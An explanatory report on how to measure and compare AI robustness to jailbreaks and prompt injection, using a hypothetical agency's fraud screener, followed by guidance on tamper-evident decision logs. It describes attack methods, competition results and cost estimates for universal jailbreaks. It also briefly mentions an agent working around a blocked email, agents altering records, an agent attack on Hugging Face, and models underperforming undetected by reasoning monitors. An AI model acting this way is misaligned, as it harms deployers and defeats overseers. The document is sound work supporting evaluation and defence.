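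Suppose one supplier reports that attackers beat its screener 5 percent of the time, and a rival reports 20 percent. If the first supplier's attackers had one attempt each, while the rival's had 50 and could read the confidence scores, the agency can't tell from these rates which screener is safer. Testing more claims under the same two sets of rules would make each rate more precise, but the rates still wouldn't be comparable.

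The chosen goals may also include requests that a model is allowed to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large published comparison of jailbreaks. Some asked for help that no provider's policy seems to forbid, such as tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in the category of political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. The comparison had reported attack success rates above 80 percent in that category, which a model could have produced by answering only requests that the policy didn't clearly forbid.

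### How many attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a paper that reported success rates of 89 percent for its new attack and 31 percent for an older one on the same model. The older attack collected one response to each request, while the new one varied the model's sampling settings to collect 392 and used a scoring program to choose the most promising. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98 percent, so the new attack had a large advantage regardless of its merits.

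The general formula, for K independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, is

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If every goal has the same 1 percent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, 63 percent of goals are expected to succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If instead one goal in a hundred succeeds every time and the other 99 never do, the average success rate per attempt is still 1 percent, but only 1 percent of goals succeed after 100 attempts.

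| | One attempt per goal | 100 attempts per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 1 percent of the time | 1 percent | 63 percent |
| One goal in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1 percent | 1 percent |

A test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish these systems, though they need different fixes. Anyone patient enough can break the first, so limiting attempts would help a great deal. The second has one weakness that the developer needs to find and fix, and a limit would do nothing. As with the steady and erratic screeners, a second attempt at each goal is enough to start distinguishing them.

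Real models lie between these extremes, and their sampling settings affect where. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of these settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20 percent, except at the highest temperatures. But as the settings became more random, more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and the best-of-49 rate rose. They also sent the 160 requests from the jailbreak comparison to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and got a success rate of 83 percent. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that comparison had scored 88 percent on the same model, although with a different judge.

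In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness at an ordinary sampling temperature. They sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B. On a single attempt, the model gave no harmful answers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. After 100 attempts, it had answered half of the requests at least once, according to the strictest of their automated judges. A rough manual check put the share at 42 percent.

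Changing the number of attempts allowed can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On another model, Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64 percent of the time with up to 25 responses per goal, and one that wraps the request in fiction succeeded 32 percent of the time with only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks at most five responses per goal, the rewriting attack fell to 16 percent and the fictional one rose to 66 percent. The new rules also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not account for the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing success rates for a range of attempt limits. The agency would find these rates more useful than a single one, because it can decide how many claims one person may file and then look up the risk at that number.

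### Who decides that an attack worked

In the same study, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack on three small models and judged the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases. A fine-tuned classifier gave each response a risk score. A language model, Qwen3-30B, rated how specific and how convincing each response was, from 1 to 5 each, and gave any refusal zero. The attack counted as successful if the two ratings added up to more than 6.

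One kind of attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. On 150 combinations of request and model, it succeeded 144 times (96.0 percent) according to keyword matching, 94 times (62.7 percent) according to the classifier and 4 times (2.7 percent) according to the Qwen3 judge. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under Qwen3. When the researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses, they found that 31 neither refused the request nor helped with it, but only translated it back into English.

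Qwen3 isn't the strictest judge on every attack. For the fictional attack, it counted 56 successes out of 150, while the classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent set of correct labels, so they can't say how often each judge was wrong. Qwen3-30B had also helped to construct some of the attacks it was judging. The models are small and two of them are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the problem of judging doesn't depend on the models' age.

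Researchers define a successful attack in different ways. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven well-known studies whose criteria include the absence of a refusal, a direct reply, harmfulness, and a breach of Meta's or OpenAI's policy. The paper's own judge removes material unrelated to the original request, then checks whether what remains is a complete answer. It agreed with human labels on 97.27 percent of 330 difficult responses, all from one model, GPT-4o mini. That figure measures accuracy only against the paper's criterion, and someone worried about dangerous instructions might reasonably count a partial answer as a success.

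Even a good judge distorts a low rate. Suppose attackers really succeed 2 percent of the time, and the judge detects 90 percent of successes but also wrongly reports 5 percent of failures as successes:

reported rate = 0.90 × 2 percent + 0.05 × 98 percent = 6.7 percent

Nearly three quarters of the reported successes are false alarms. Testers can correct for the judge's errors, as with any grading by a language model, but they need to know its error rates for the system and attack in question. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks succeed exactly half the time, with a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. The judge would still report a success rate of 60 percent for the first system and 46 percent for the second if it counted as successes 90 percent of successful attacks and 30 percent of failed ones on the first, but 76 percent and 16 percent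 on the second.

Judging errors can inflate the attack success rate more when each request is repeated. If a judge has a 5 percent false-alarm rate and examines 100 responses to each request, it will report at least one success for over 99 percent of requests to a perfectly safe model, provided its errors are independent. Similarly, when Nguyen and colleagues repeated their 50 plain requests 100 times, keyword matching reported success on all 50, and some of the responses were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

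### A baseline without the attack

Some attacks "succeed" on requests that the model would have granted anyway. A paired design deals with this by putting each request to the system twice, once plainly and once with the attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, uses this design in a test that Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Its main measure is

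resilience gap = share of safe responses without the attack − share of safe responses under attack

The threat model is narrow because the attacker has only black-box access, sends one text message, and can't adapt it after seeing the reply. The benchmark has 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm, and reports results for 11 attacks against eight models with openly available weights. Its judge scores separately whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives usable help, because a model can condemn something and then explain how to do it. A response counts as unsafe if it gets the highest score on either scale.

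Across all eight models, attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The categories that models handled best without an attack were not much safer than the others under attack. For example, unsafe responses to requests about violent crime rose from 1.56 percent to 16.67 percent, though the first figure is rough because it works out to only three responses out of 192. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 percentage points.

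Three of the larger models had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to interpret the disguised request, that the judge may have failed to interpret the answer, or that the models may have detected the disguise and refused. Whatever the reason, a negative gap offers little protection, because an attacker can make the same request without the disguise.

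The judge is a more serious problem. When checked against human labels, it missed 16.4 percent of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones as unsafe. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, a model that never gave an unsafe response would score 37.9 percent, and no mix of safe and unsafe responses could average as low as 18.65. The responses in the human check must therefore have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark as a whole. This means nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results, and the true gap could be noticeably above or below 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and rely more on grades that compare each model with a reference system, which helps only to the extent that the judge makes the same errors on every system.

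They also withhold the attack prompts so that nobody can reuse them and developers can't train models to pass. Outsiders therefore have little way to check how strong the attacks are, although MLCommons lets authorised auditors see the full evidence.

The agency could use the same paired design. Suppose the screener clears 50 of the 500 confirmed frauds as filed and 100 after testers alter the documents in each (the results are invented). The attack success rate is 20 percent, but the screener clears 10 percent without any attack, so the gap is 10 percentage points.

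The gap is a net figure, so it can understate the damage. Suppose the alterations changed 60 frauds from flagged to cleared, and 10 from cleared to flagged because the altered versions looked suspicious. A ring that filed every claim in both forms would get at least one copy of 110 frauds, or 22 percent, past the screener. A fair baseline is the result of filing the original twice, since the screener's inconsistency alone would let some extra copies through.

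### One attack, many settings

Most kinds of attack have settings that the attacker chooses, such as how many examples to include or how heavily to disguise the request. A published success rate is often the rate for only the combination of settings that worked best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) recommends that researchers publish the best rate, the mean over all the combinations tested, and the *union coverage*, which is the share of requests that succeed under at least one combination.

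They tried one attack, which teaches the model a private code, in 36 settings on 100 harmful requests. Against Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81 percent of requests and the average across settings was about 16 percent, but all 100 requests succeeded under at least one setting. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting succeeded on 17 percent and the average was under 3 percent, but 43 percent of requests succeeded under at least one setting. A defender who read only the best rate would have overestimated the attack's reliability and also believed that 83 of the 100 requests to the Llama model were safe from it, when only 57 failed under every setting.

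The mean is the weakest of the three figures. It depends on which settings the tester happened to include, and adding 36 useless ones would halve it without making the attack any less dangerous. An attacker who has practised on a similar model won't choose settings at random anyway. MLCommons works on that assumption, and uses the settings that did best in trials on three other models. (One of the three later turned out to be among the eight under test, so its gap may be too large.)

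Union coverage comes closest to what a determined attacker could achieve, but it involves 36 attempts at each request. Repeating the best setting 36 times might produce some of the same successes, and a tester can check this by running that comparison. For the ring in the agency's threat model, which can file 200 claims, the most useful figure would be the share of frauds that get through at least once in a stated number of filings, compared with the same share for unaltered claims filed equally often.

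## Testing against attackers who adapt

Suppose the hypothetical agency tries 50 published attacks on its screener, and together they get 25 of the 500 confirmed frauds past it. Someone with the same access could therefore get at least 5 percent of those frauds through. The true share could be much higher, because other attacks might work on frauds that these 50 failed to get through. A fixed list of attacks can only set a lower bound, which becomes less informative once suppliers know the list, since they can block those attacks without blocking similar ones.

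In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks against each of 12 published defences for language models. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The rate for one defence rose from 2 percent on a standard set of attacks to 96 percent, and the rate for the most resistant was 71 percent. Nasr and colleagues used plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Their results therefore don't show that an ordinary criminal would do as well, and they still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

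The US government found a similar jump when it tested a single model against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places hostile instructions in material that a language model reads, such as an email or web page. The screener is exposed to this attack because it reads letters that claimants upload. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting such attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI released in January 2025, reports that the strongest attack already known succeeded 11 percent of the time, while the strongest attack that CAISI and UK AISI developed for this model succeeded 81 percent of the time.

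The testers developed the attacks on some tasks and tested them on others, so the 81 percent doesn't come from fitting an attack to the test cases. The attacks also worked in three simulated settings that the testers hadn't designed them for.

CAISI also looked at five actions an attacker might want from the agent, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attacks' average success rate was 57 percent after one attempt but only 80 percent after 25 attempts, so some cases must have been much more resistant than others. CAISI recommends reporting each action separately, because an average gives the harmless email and the ransom demand equal weight.

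### Recording the search

An adaptive test needs a record of how hard the attackers tried, as well as a threat model. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that failure is weak evidence that the defence works if the attackers spent only an hour on it.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the record matters. Recent Gemini models fail on fewer than 1 percent of attacks carried over from a public competition. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built automated attackers from language models and gave each one up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The table gives the results for Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested.

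| Model used by the attacker | Tries counted | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three weaker Gemini models | 150 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13 of 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34 of 100 |

A developer could truthfully report any of these figures. Even the last one could have been higher with a larger budget. The strongest attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in another 21 within the next 170, so it was still succeeding in new scenarios when the budget ran out.

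The test probably made the model look weaker than it would be in use. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the model. They also gave the attackers harmless goals, such as adding an entry to a health log, to measure whether the model follows stray instructions at all. A model might resist more firmly if told to steal something.

The agency could write its own record in a few sentences, as in this invented example. Three experienced testers had access to the underlying model but not to the screener's confidence scores. They worked for 120 hours in total and filed 200 test claims. They found their first way past the screener after 31 hours, and it worked on 40 percent of 250 frauds they had never seen. They stopped because the paid hours ran out. If the record left out why they stopped, a reader might assume that they had run out of ideas.

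### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Public competitions can supply far more attackers than an agency could hire. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the AI security company Gray Swan ran with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants tried to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it.

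Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Every model failed at least once, which is unsurprising even at the lowest attack success rate, 0.5 percent. If each attempt independently has that chance of success, at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99.3 percent likely. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts.

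Its failures were concentrated, though, in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. If attempts had been spread evenly, at about 324 per scenario, and each had been equally likely to succeed, only about 7 scenarios would have had no successful attacks, rather than 24. Either the model is much better at resisting some attacks than others, or participants put less effort into some scenarios. A buyer would want to know which, because an agent with a few weak spots could still be safe for work that avoids them.

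The rate per attempt also depends on who enters and what they choose to submit. Participants could try an attack, see the agent's response, and submit only what looked promising for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8 percent succeeded. If a thousand beginners had joined and failed every time, the rate would have fallen without any model becoming safer. For each model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so a longer competition would probably have produced more successes.

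Gray Swan later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. They worked 53 percent of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, and 2.5 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. A strong model tested on attacks collected from weak models will therefore look almost invulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions partly for this reason, since they show what determined people can do to models that already resist the known attacks.

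*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger competition, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in March and April 2025 for a prize pool of $171,800. Over 60,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.3 percent. The similarity to the later 3.2 percent is a coincidence, because the competitions used different models, scenarios and rules. The organisers made a benchmark from the 2025 attacks, and the attack success rate was close to 100 percent on every agent they tested.

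### Expert hours

A success rate doesn't show how hard the attackers had to work, so the UK AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across many forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that for biological misuse, this took 10 minutes on one system and over 7 hours on another released six months later. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

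The comparison rests on one search of each of two unnamed systems. The first search was quick because the weakness was already public, while the second required a new attack. A single search also gives only a rough estimate of the average time needed. If successes came at random, at a constant rate per hour, one 7-hour search would be compatible with an average of 2 to 280 hours, and the 40-fold ratio with a true ratio of about 1 to 1,600. Real searches are probably less erratic, because experts build on what they have learned, but the size of the improvement is still very uncertain.

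The time needed to jailbreak a model also varies with the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team, reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reports that the same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system covered by its trends report, and expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

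### Money

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has estimated the cost of searching for universal attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks and tried them on leading models. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as explosives or hacking.

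They found 63 universal attacks on Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of about $278 each. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A criminal may need only one attack and can stop after finding it. For someone like that, Timm and colleagues estimate

cost ≈ price per request × requests per attack tried × attacks tried before one succeeds × correction for near-duplicates

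The correction for near-duplicates is needed because ten versions of the same idea are harder to come across than ten different ideas. The attacker saves money by testing each attack on 8 requests first and running the full 103 only if it does well. If a tenth of attacks pass the first check, the average is 17.5 requests per attack. At 3 cents a request, with one attack in 50 universal and no near-duplicates, the expected cost of finding a universal attack is about $26. These inputs are invented.

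Using its real data, FAR.AI estimated costs of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 in four of the five areas, and found nothing in the fifth, biology. An attacker who skipped the first check would pay $719 to $954. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the prices because it stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried. The prices cover only the use of the models, and a real attacker would first have to build or obtain tools like FAR.AI's.

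Money is the easiest of these units to compare with what an attacker could earn. If a false claim pays several thousand dollars, a bypass costing $278 won't deter a fraud ring. Needing seven hours of a rare expert's time might deter it, unless the ring can buy the finished attack from someone else. The success rate is more useful for estimating how many claims will get through once the ring has a working attack.

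### What "none found" allows one to infer

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had "held". By the same rule as for rare errors, if none of 1,000 attacks drawn at random from the pool succeeds, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of the attacks in the pool are universal. But the pool contains over 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 universal attacks could remain.

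The result also depends on how the tester searches the pool. An experienced red-teamer built another 500 attacks by hand from the same techniques. Of these, 385 (77 percent) were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 (46 percent) on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3 and 1.8 percent of the random attacks. None was universal on the other two models. This is probably better evidence of those two models' resistance to attack than the random search, but it can't be used to estimate the percentage of universal attacks in the whole pool, because the 500 attacks weren't a random sample.

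Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal attack on these two models, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200. That estimate holds only for an attacker who searches this pool at random. The pool leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. FAR.AI's test is therefore a very long fixed list of attacks with an estimated cost for searching it. Because these two models withstood the test, the lower bound it gives on their vulnerability is zero.

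Grading errors may also have hidden some successes, because the automatic judges missed 23.6 percent of the responses that humans labeled successful. If that rate held throughout, an attack that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent and wouldn't count as universal.

### Contestants, criminals and the age of a result

Some differences between contestants and real attackers raise the measured rate of successful attacks, and others lower it. In the 2026 competition, contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and the organisers had asked for suppliers' separate filters to be switched off. A criminal would usually know less and face more defences. But a ring that hoped to take millions from a benefit fund might work much harder than people sharing $40,000, and could spread an attack over several exchanges, which the rules didn't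 allow. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single exchange, which is true only if the contestants found the best attacks available.

A few skilled people also had a large influence on the results. The analysis found five families of nearly identical attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios, and four of these families each came from a different person. If those four people hadn't entered, some models might have looked safer.

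People may not remain the best attackers. In a 2025 comparison by Nasr and colleagues, human contestants together succeeded in every case and an automated search succeeded in 69 percent, although the humans had the advantage of numbers. A year later, Kurakin and colleagues reported that human attackers had almost stopped succeeding against the newest models, while the team's automated attacker still sometimes succeeded.

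Gray Swan repeats its competition with new scenarios and models for this reason. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. A result can go out of date even if the tested model stays the same, because attackers can switch to a better model. Within 150 tries, attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 24 of 100 scenarios when the attacker used Gemini 3.6 Flash, and in 66 when it used Gemini 4 Argon. The agency would therefore have to repeat its test whenever the supplier updates the screener and whenever fraudsters get access to a much better model.

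## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

However well the agency tests its screener, the screener will flag some honest claimants, and some of them will appeal. Suppose, in another invented case, that it flagged a claimant in March, an examiner ruled the claim fraudulent in April, and the claimant's lawyer asks in November how that happened. The supplier has replaced the model twice since March, so the agency can't find out from the current system and has to rely on records it kept at the time.

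### What an investigator needs

| Record | In the March case | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The form, wage report and payslip photo, as they reached the model | Whether the filter had rejected the payslip |
| Version and settings | The dated model version, host, instructions and temperature | Which of three models raised the flag |
| Retrieved material | The past wages that the search tool returned that day | Whether the employer corrected its figures later |
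| Tool calls | Each search, with its errors and retries | Whether a failed search looked like missing wages |
| Output | The flag, stated confidence and reasons, word for word | What the examiner had to go on |
| The human's part | Who reviewed the flag, what they opened and what they decided | Whether anyone checked the flag |
| Times | The time of every step, on one clock | Whether the examiner read the file before deciding |

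*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from one run to the next, recommends logging the whole sequence of steps, because the final answer often doesn't show where two runs diverged. The first item to log is the "constructed context", the full text that the software assembles and sends to the model. For the screener, this includes the agency's instructions, the wage records and whatever the software read off the payslip, so the claim form alone would not show everything the model received.

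A log can list every step and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of a database query logged without its search terms or the data it returned. In another of its examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent then sends a modified version. If the log omits the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or worked around a rule.

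One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a rule requires examiners to contact the claimant before finding fraud, but the log has no field for that contact, nobody can tell from the log whether they followed it. An empty field is ambiguous, because the examiner may not have contacted the claimant or may have done so without recording it. An explicit entry such as "no contact attempted" removes that ambiguity.

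### Flight recorders and ordinary logs

Programmers design most software logs to help them find faults, and they choose what to record. Administrators can often edit or delete the files afterwards. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording tool for AI agents, points out that without cryptographic protection, a tampered log looks exactly like a genuine one.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an AI operator's own records, however careful, to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. It says people trust a flight recorder because parties other than the operator build it, seal it and control who opens it. The paper proposes adding a security chip that the operator did not design, which can confirm the identity of the platform writing the records. The agency would still need those records, because the chip can't show who authorised a decision or for what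 purpose.

AI agents, as well as their operators, could alter the record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into that year's OpenAI/Hugging Face incident. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The paper concludes that evidence about agents should not depend only on records that the agents can influence. The invented screener can do little except look up wages and write its results, so a manager who wants a bad decision to look better is a greater threat to the agency's records than the model is.

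### Making tampering evident

A *cryptographic hash function* turns any file into a short string of characters, which works as a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and there is no known practical way to build a second file that matches a given fingerprint. The agency can use this to chain its log entries together:

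1. The software writes the first entry and calculates its fingerprint.
2. It writes the second entry, attaches the first fingerprint to it, and calculates the fingerprint of the two together.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so each fingerprint depends on everything before it:

   fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

4. At the end of each day, the agency sends the latest fingerprint to someone it doesn't control, such as the state auditor.
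5. To check the log, an investigator recalculates the whole chain and compares the result with the auditor's copy.

If someone changes the confidence in the March entry from 55 to 95 percent, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one change. A forger with full access to the log could quickly recalculate them all, which is why the fourth step matters. Once the auditor holds a day's fingerprint, any rewriting of that day or an earlier one will show up.

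*Auditable Agents* ranks log protection in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change entries undetected. At the second, people can add entries but not delete or reorder them. The third uses a hash chain, and the fourth adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. In the paper's tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, too little to notice in a screener that takes seconds to read a claim.

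These measures don't ensure that an entry is true. A hash chain will preserve a statement that was false when entered, and it doesn't reveal claims that were never logged. The agency can detect missing claims by giving each claimant a numbered receipt and comparing the receipts with the log.

### What to keep, for how long, and the cost to privacy

Storing a record of every claim costs little. If each of the agency's 100,000 claims a year needed 10 megabytes, mostly for photographs, the total would be one terabyte, which fits on a single ordinary disk. Logging only the flagged claims is therefore hard to justify, especially since the agency would then have no way to examine the frauds the screener cleared.

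Privacy is the more serious problem. A complete log creates a second copy of people's payslips, bank details and letters about why they lost their jobs, and that copy could be stolen too. The agency could instead store each document once, in its claims archive, and put only the document's fingerprint in the log. The investigator could then check that the archived payslip is the one the model read. But a fingerprint can't restore a lost document. Reporters found signs of record corruption in Michigan, and fingerprints would have revealed that kind of corruption but not repaired it.

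Keeping fingerprints in the chain also lets the agency delete a document without breaking it. But someone could still recover a short item, such as a date of birth, by calculating the fingerprint of every possible date and looking for a match. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to each document before calculating its fingerprint, and delete that number along with the document.

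How long to keep records depends mainly on how late a dispute can arise. A federal court was still ruling on MiDAS seven years after Michigan began using it. One reasonable arrangement is to keep versions, settings, outputs and times for many years, keep documents until the last date for an appeal, and suspend all deletion once a dispute begins.

Someone also has to decide what happens when logging fails. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970, which appears in *Artificial intelligence* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), would require developers to document this, including what the system does if the log's memory fills up. They would also have to justify their criteria for logging an event, the precision of the timestamps and any limits they set to protect privacy. If a screener doesn't stop payments, pausing it until the log works again seems better than letting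 it flag people without recording it.

### Why running the model again may give a different answer

An investigator who still had access to the March model might run the claim through it again, but the result could differ from the original even if nobody had changed anything.

At each step, a language model gives every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the software usually picks a token using a pseudo-random number. Pseudo-random numbers come from a formula, so anyone who knows the starting value, or *seed*, can reproduce them. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model produce identical text if their weights, input, software, seed and arithmetic all match.

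The arithmetic can be hard to match because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the variation to how servers group requests. A server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects how the server splits up the sums. The same request can therefore get different answers depending on how busy the server is.

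The company asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, which removes the random choice of tokens, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the company had not put much effort into making it faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on this work in SGLang, a program for running language models. An agency that hosts its own model could therefore ask for reproducible output.

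A re-run is less likely to change the decision in clear cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs, and found the variation negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose that in March the screener gave "flag" a probability of 0.600, and flagged the claim because the pseudo-random number, 0.598, was below that. If a re-run with the same seed puts the probability at 0.596, the screener will clear the claim. So a re-run is least dependable for borderline claims, which are probably also where mistakes are most common.

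Things outside the model also change. The employer may have corrected its wage report since March, and reusing the same seed won't restore the old version. An investigator can give the model the original search result only if the agency kept it. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, checked recorded runs of AI agents and found that none held enough information to re-run a decision under altered conditions, such as different permissions.

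So if the supplier has retired the model, the agency doesn't control the servers, or any of the inputs came from live data, the stored output has to serve as the evidence of what happened. All three conditions are likely for a screener built on a commercial model.

Re-runs can still show how typical a decision was. If the March version flags the same claim in 55 of 100 runs, it was almost as likely not to flag the claim the first time, and an appeal judge might well want to know that.

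### What happened and why

The March record would include the screener's paragraph of reasons. This would prove that the model gave those reasons, but not that they produced the flag. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, distinguish accounts that rationalise an outcome from explanations that give testable evidence of why a system behaved as it did. An untested paragraph from a language model could be either.

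Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log this reasoning, including any plans the agent rejected. The evidence on how far to trust it is mixed. Solozobov's review cites a 2025 finding by Guan and colleagues that monitoring works better when the monitor reads the model's reasoning than when it sees only the model's actions, so the reasoning must carry some real information. The review also cites a 2025 finding by Li and Siegel that models can deliberately underperform undetected by a monitor that reads their reasoning.

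Those studies are about detecting misbehaviour, so they don't show how often the stated reasons for an ordinary decision are true. They do suggest that a suspicious passage in the text is worth investigating, and that a model may have misbehaved even if its text looks innocent.

An investigator can test a stated reason by changing the claim. Suppose the reason given in the March paragraph is a gap between the claimant's wages and the employer's report. The investigator makes a copy of the claim in which the two figures agree, then runs the model 100 times on the original and 100 times on the copy. If the number of flags falls from 92 to 15, the gap mattered. If it falls only from 92 to 90, the gap was not needed for the flag, though it might still have been enough to cause one if something else in the claim was also enough. This test requires the March version of the model, so the agency's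 contract should require the supplier to keep old versions available for as long as claimants can appeal.

### An audit drill

An agency can measure how well its records work by trying to reconstruct decisions from them. The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from a real audit.

Someone outside the screener's team randomly selects 200 of the past year's decisions from the list of claims received, because a sample from the screener's log would leave out any claims missing from it. Investigators who had no part in the decisions then try to reconstruct each one using only stored records, filling in every row of the table at the start of this section.

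| Stage | Decisions | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 200 | |
| Have complete records | 190 | 95.0 percent |
| Also identify the exact version | 184 | 96.8 percent |
| Investigators can fully reconstruct | 171 | 92.9 percent |

The result is 171 out of 200, or 85.5 percent. The usual standard error formula gives a margin of 4.9 points, or an interval of 80.6 to 90.4 percent. The margin would be wider if the failures came in groups, for example because one faulty software update had damaged a week of records.

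The stages show where to look for the cause. In six records, the version field might contain only the word "latest". In another 13, the payslip link might lead to a file that the claimant has since replaced. Checking only that every field was filled in would have given a result of 95 percent.

The investigators should also record how long each reconstruction takes. An average over the successful ones would leave out the 29 failures, so a better measure is the share of all 200 that they finish within a set time. If they finish 140 within two hours, that share is 70 percent.

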